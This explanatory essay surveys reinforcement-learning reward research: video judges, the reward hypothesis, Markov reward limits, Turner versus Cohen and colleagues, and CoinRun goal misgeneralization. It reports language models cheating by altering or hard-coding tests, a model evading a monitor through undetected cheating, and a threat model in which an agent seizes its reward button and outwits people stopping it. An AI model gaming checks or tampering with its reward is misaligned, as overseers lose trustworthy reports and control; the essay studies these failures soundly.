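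By 2026, researchers were using similar judges to train embodied world models. These are neural networks that generate video of what a robot's camera would see as the robot carries out an instruction. The network in training is the video generator, and the judge rewards it for realistic videos in which the robot completes its task. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained generators with two existing judges, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, and found little improvement in the videos. They then looked for bad videos with high scores and found four kinds:

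| Fault in the video | Score from the judge |
|---|---|
| Blur, shadows or an obstruction hid physical errors | 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality |
| The robot hardly moved | 2.76 out of 5 for following the instruction |
| The background had lost its detail | 0.80 out of 1 for visual quality |
| The movement was physically impossible | 3 out of 5 for physics |

The first fault resembles the gripper's because in both cases the evaluator could not see what had gone wrong. But two of the scores are middling, and the first video received 0.35 out of 1 for matching its description. The rewards also stayed within a narrow range during training, whereas reward hacking usually raises the proxy reward. These examples are therefore better evidence that the judges miss some faults than that the generator had learned to exploit this.

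Li and colleagues address this with a judge that scores videos in stages. It first assesses the video as a whole to set priorities for the detailed scores. It then checks visual quality, instruction following, task completion and physical plausibility, in that order. A video must pass a threshold at each stage to score anything at the next, so a blurred video gets no credit for appearing to complete the task. The judge splits difficult judgements into smaller questions, scores each separately, and finally checks its scores for consistency. The team developed these rules over more than 20 rounds, checking several hundred videos by hand in each.

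On 100 instructions, the new judge agreed with human evaluators 91% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 82%, on physical plausibility, which matters a great deal if a robot is to learn from the videos. The test videos came from a generator that had not yet been trained against this judge. A proxy can be accurate for ordinary behaviour and fail once a learner optimizes it, as happened with the boat in the lagoon.

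Li and colleagues combined the judge with a new exploration method that varies the moving parts of a scene more than the background. On the robotics part of a benchmark called PAI-Bench, the score for reasoning and correct action rose by 0.80 points, from 83.61 to 84.41, for a generator with two billion parameters. It rose by 3.08 points for one with four billion. Other tests of the larger generator suggest where its gain came from:

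| Version of the larger generator | Score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83.87 |
| New judge with an earlier exploration method | 84.03 |
| New judge with the new exploration method | 85.63 |
| The same, with training and final videos at higher resolutions | 86.95 |

With the earlier exploration method, the new judge improved the score by only 0.16 points. Most of the gain appeared with the new exploration method and higher resolutions, although the versions also differed in other settings. The new exploration method was not tested with an old judge, so the judge's benefit remains uncertain. The benchmark scores also came from the same family of models as the judge, so both could have rewarded the same mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that better video scores do not establish better robot control.

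A judge that misses some faults can also do harm when designers use it to give penalties. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by changing the test of its answer. A monitor detected only one way of cheating. When the researchers penalized that method, the model stopped using it but cheated in an undetected way in about 26% of attempts. Their own method, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and lets detected cheating alter only a set of added parameters, which they remove after training. GRAFT reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. The reinforcement learning tests used small models (135 million to 8 billion parameters) and monitors with simple blind spots the researchers chose.

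## Does a trained agent seek reward? The dispute from 2021 to 2026

Since 2021 researchers have disputed two assumptions about reward. Anyone who tunes a reward function assumes that some reward function can describe the task, and many people also assume that an agent trained on rewards will end up wanting them.

### The reward hypothesis and "reward is enough"

According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that maximizing expected total reward covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes." This claim concerns only what rewards can express, not what abilities an agent will gain by pursuing them.

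In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. It has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, remember where things are, handle them, and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. A robot that succeeded would therefore have perception, memory, motor control and some social skill, although nobody had rewarded these separately. They thought the choice of reward might hardly matter. Even a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to learn about tides, use tools and set up a pebble-collecting company.

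"Reward is enough" cites AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and discovered new opening sequences. But every game of Go soon ends in a win or a loss, so even an untrained player receives the signal. A robot rewarded for collecting pebbles has to find the first one by chance, which may take a very long time, as Whitehead's calculations showed. The hypothesis avoids this difficulty by assuming an agent that is already good at maximizing reward, perhaps through algorithms nobody has discovered yet. With the algorithms of 2026, engineers still need long lists of reward terms to get a robot to walk well.

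### A task that no Markov reward captures

Nearly all the reward functions described so far are Markov, which means that each reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks have no reward function of this kind. One example has only two states and two actions.

Suppose a robot walks back and forth past two pillars. It should pass one of them, either one, on the left and the other on the right. Let a and b be the rewards for passing the first pillar on the left and on the right, and let c and d be the corresponding rewards for the second.

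| First pillar | Second pillar | Acceptable? | Reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Yes | a + d |
| Right | Left | Yes | b + c |
| Left | Left | No | a + c |
| Right | Right | No | b + d |

The two acceptable rows add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of the four numbers can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor in every row.

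The problem disappears if the state records which side of the last pillar the robot passed. The designer can then give +1 for every change of side. Abel and colleagues' other example, always moving in the same direction across a grid, has a similar solution. The theorem therefore limits what a reward can express with a given description of the state. To reward a robot for alternating its feet, for instance, the state must record which foot moved last.

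The researchers tested how common such tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people want robots to do, so these figures don't show how often an engineer would encounter the problem.

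Abel and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. A policy's return is a sum of visit counts multiplied by rewards, so each requirement that one policy score higher than another is a linear inequality, and standard methods can solve many of these together quickly. The algorithm needs a complete model of a finite environment. A task may also have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single reward function that works in both.

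### One number or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) objected to using a single number as the reward at all. If a designer adds up several objectives with fixed weights, some compromises can't be produced by any choice of weights. One example is the moderate gait, which was not the best of the three gaits under any penalty weight.

Strict priorities cause a different problem. Suppose a delivery robot should never accept a higher risk of injuring someone in exchange for delivering more parcels. If each parcel gives a reward of 1 and an injury a penalty of w, one more parcel outweighs any increase in risk smaller than 1/w. Even if w is one million, the robot would accept an extra one-in-two-million chance of injuring someone to deliver one more parcel. No finite penalty enforces the priority unless the robot's possible risk levels differ by at least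 some minimum amount, as they do in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' formula for a sufficient penalty.

Vamplew and colleagues propose giving the agent a separate reward for each objective and a rule for choosing among the possible trade-offs. If the owner later decides that battery life matters more than speed, the agent can change its behaviour quickly because it has already been learning about both. After an accident, it can also report which trade-off it made. In the pillar task, one reward could count passes on the left and another passes on the right, and the agent would have to make at least one of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of rewards can pick it out in this way.

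Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and food has a higher value in the brain of a hungry animal. This evidence is weaker than the mathematics, because a single reward can also depend on hunger if hunger is part of the state. They accept that an agent with one reward might develop several internal ones, as evolution produced animals with several drives, but they think building them in is more practical.

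### The axioms behind the hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They then prove that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

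1. Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
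5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that a utility, a number for how good each history is, can represent the preferences. A designer could make each reward equal to the change in utility, but that reward might depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. It includes the discount factor, which in this theorem may differ from step to step.

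The pillar task violates the fifth axiom. It is better for the robot to pass the second pillar on the opposite side from the first, so the better side of the second pillar depends on how the robot passed the first. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse which one is better.

A limit on average cost violates independence. In the example of the three gaits, the moderate gait is preferred to the fast one because the fast one breaks the limit of two stumbles per run. But if the robot uses the cautious gait in 8 runs out of 11, it can use the fast gait in the other three and meet the limit, with the return of about 71, while using the moderate gait in those three gives only about 61. Mixing in the cautious gait reverses the preference, so a goal with such a limit falls outside the hypothesis, although engineers use these limits successfully.

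People often violate the first four axioms, but Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a refutation, because a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. A more serious objection is that some goals may lack a complete ranking. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means rejecting goals whose parts can't be compared or measured on a common scale.

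### Turner's case that training does not produce reward seekers

Even a reward function that describes the task perfectly does not determine what the trained agent will pursue. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner argues that training will not usually produce a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task unrewarded.

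Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to repeat its recent actions in similar situations. Because the robot's network was processing images of trash and bins during those actions, training builds up a tendency to put trash away. The robot may later become able to predict that pressing the button brings reward, but that prediction has never influenced a rewarded action, and Turner sees no reason why it should start to control what the robot does. A robot that plans for tidy rooms would even have a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

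Training selects for high reward, so one could object that it should favour agents that aim at reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success without making that their main aim.

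Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim. It fails because the policy-gradient update changes every weight that could make a well-rewarded action more likely, including weights that had no part in choosing it. For example, a unit in a robot's network might respond to blue walls but have no effect on the robot's actions because its outgoing weight is zero. After a success in a blue room, the update changes that weight, and blue walls begin to affect what the robot does.

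In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. Some other learners do learn to pursue the button. Tabular Q-learning, for example, eventually learns the value of pressing it if it tries everything often enough. Turner replies that no practical robot explores so thoroughly, because one that did would soon destroy itself. He accepts that an accidental press early in training could start a habit, and recommends keeping the button out of reach during that period. He also concedes that some people seem to value reward for its own sake, which he considers the best remaining evidence against his view.

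### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's case that a planner would take control

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion about an agent that plans using hypotheses about what brings it reward. Suppose an inspector presses a button every evening if the floor is clean. Either the clean floors or the button presses could explain the robot's past rewards, and the robot can't rule out the button by cleaning alone. To test which one brings reward, it has to press the button itself while the floor is dirty.

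Suppose cleaning earns an average of 0.9 a day, γ is 0.99, and the robot considers the two explanations equally likely. Cleaning forever is worth 90. If the robot tries the button and the button is what counts, it can earn 1 every day from then on, worth 100. If the floor is what counts, it earns nothing that day and goes back to cleaning, worth 0.99 × 90 = 89.1. Trying the button is therefore worth about 94.6 on average, more than cleaning forever.

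This argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must be able to think of the button explanation and plan sensibly under uncertainty. It must not start with a strong bias toward the explanation its designers intended. In the example, it would leave the button alone if it gave the button explanation a probability below about 8%. The agent must also lose little by running the experiment, have some way to gain control of its reward, and be able to outwit people who try to stop it. In an article for the technology news site The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The walking robots of 2026 are far from meeting these conditions, since their policies mostly turn sensor readings into target angles for the joints.

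Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies and have concerns about all of them. One remedy is myopia, making the agent maximize only near-term reward. With γ = 0.5, cleaning is worth 1.8 and trying the button only 1.45, so the robot keeps cleaning. But it would also ignore any useful job whose reward comes much later.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose that the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. If the robot considers rewriting that function to give a reward of 1 forever, the plan scores zero, because the current function rewards clean floors and the plan produces none. This protects the function but not necessarily its inputs. If the function relies on a camera image, the robot could still score well by holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens.

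The two sides disagree mainly about what training produces. Turner accepts that AIXI, the ideal agent in the theorems about death, would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that trained networks will resemble it. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between learning from feedback and acting on what has been learned. A robot whose training has ended only acts, so a reward signal can no longer change its behaviour through learning. A robot that keeps learning does both, which gives it more chances to discover the button.

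### The coin at the end of the level

Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested what an agent had learned to pursue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. *CoinRun* (2023) followed the same procedure and trained its agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps.

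The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. Agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. It differs from reward hacking because the reward function was correct and the agents lost reward by running past the coin.

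This can happen in a very small policy. Suppose the policy chooses between left and right by weighing two inputs, one for the coin's position and one for the wall's, and the wall's input is twice as strong because the wall fills more of the image. While the coin and the wall are both on the right, each policy-gradient update changes the wall's weight twice as much as the coin's. By the time the agent goes right 99% of the time, the wall accounts for four fifths of its preference for going right. If the designer then moves the coin to the left, the agent still goes right 94% of the time.

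More varied training corrects this. When the coin is on the left and the agent happens to reach it, the update raises the coin's weight and lowers the wall's. Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralization became less likely as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

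These experiments support Turner's claim that training can produce an agent that pursues something that merely accompanied reward. They are weaker evidence about the agents that Cohen and colleagues worry about, because no action in CoinRun gives the character control over its own reward.

### Learning to avoid the wrong thing

Punishment is ambiguous in the same way. CoinRun's reward function contains no penalty, but touching lava or a monster ends the level, so the agent loses any chance of reaching the coin. An agent could learn that contact ends the level, or it could learn only to avoid certain shapes and colours. The experiments moved only the coin, so they didn't test which of these agents learn, but the learning rule gives no special weight to the actual harm.

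If a warehouse robot receives −10 for hitting a person, and everyone in its simulator wears a yellow vest, avoiding people and avoiding yellow vests earn the same return in every training episode. In a real warehouse, a robot that had learned to avoid vests might drive into a visitor in a black coat and stop in front of a stack of yellow boxes. A larger penalty wouldn't prevent this, because both policies avoid the penalty equally well in training. The designer would have to vary people's clothes and add harmless yellow objects in the simulator. Estes suspected a similar confusion in his rats, which seemed to have learned to fear the place where they were shocked.

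### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton expect agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measured effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate, and adjusted through the user's feedback. Steven Byrnes replied in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He wrote in the comments below the post that it hardly matters whether such an agent thinks explicitly about reward or has come to treat ruthless behaviour as right, because the result is the same. If so, agents might be no safer even if Turner is correct about what they pursue.

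Byrnes also distinguishes agents trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning from language models, which learn most of their behavior from pretraining on text. The best-known recent evidence about reward seeking comes from language models, so it may not apply to robots. These models have often cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. This defeats the purpose of the reward, but it doesn't make the model a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because a model can learn to do this without aiming at reward.

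The experiments by Ward and colleagues have the same limitation. A model penalized for detected cheating still cheated in undetected ways. A model that aimed at reward would do this, but so would one in which training had only strengthened the behaviors that still earned reward. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to do with reward what Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. After training, they could stop all further learning, show the agent a new button that delivers reward without the task, and see whether it abandons the task to press the button.
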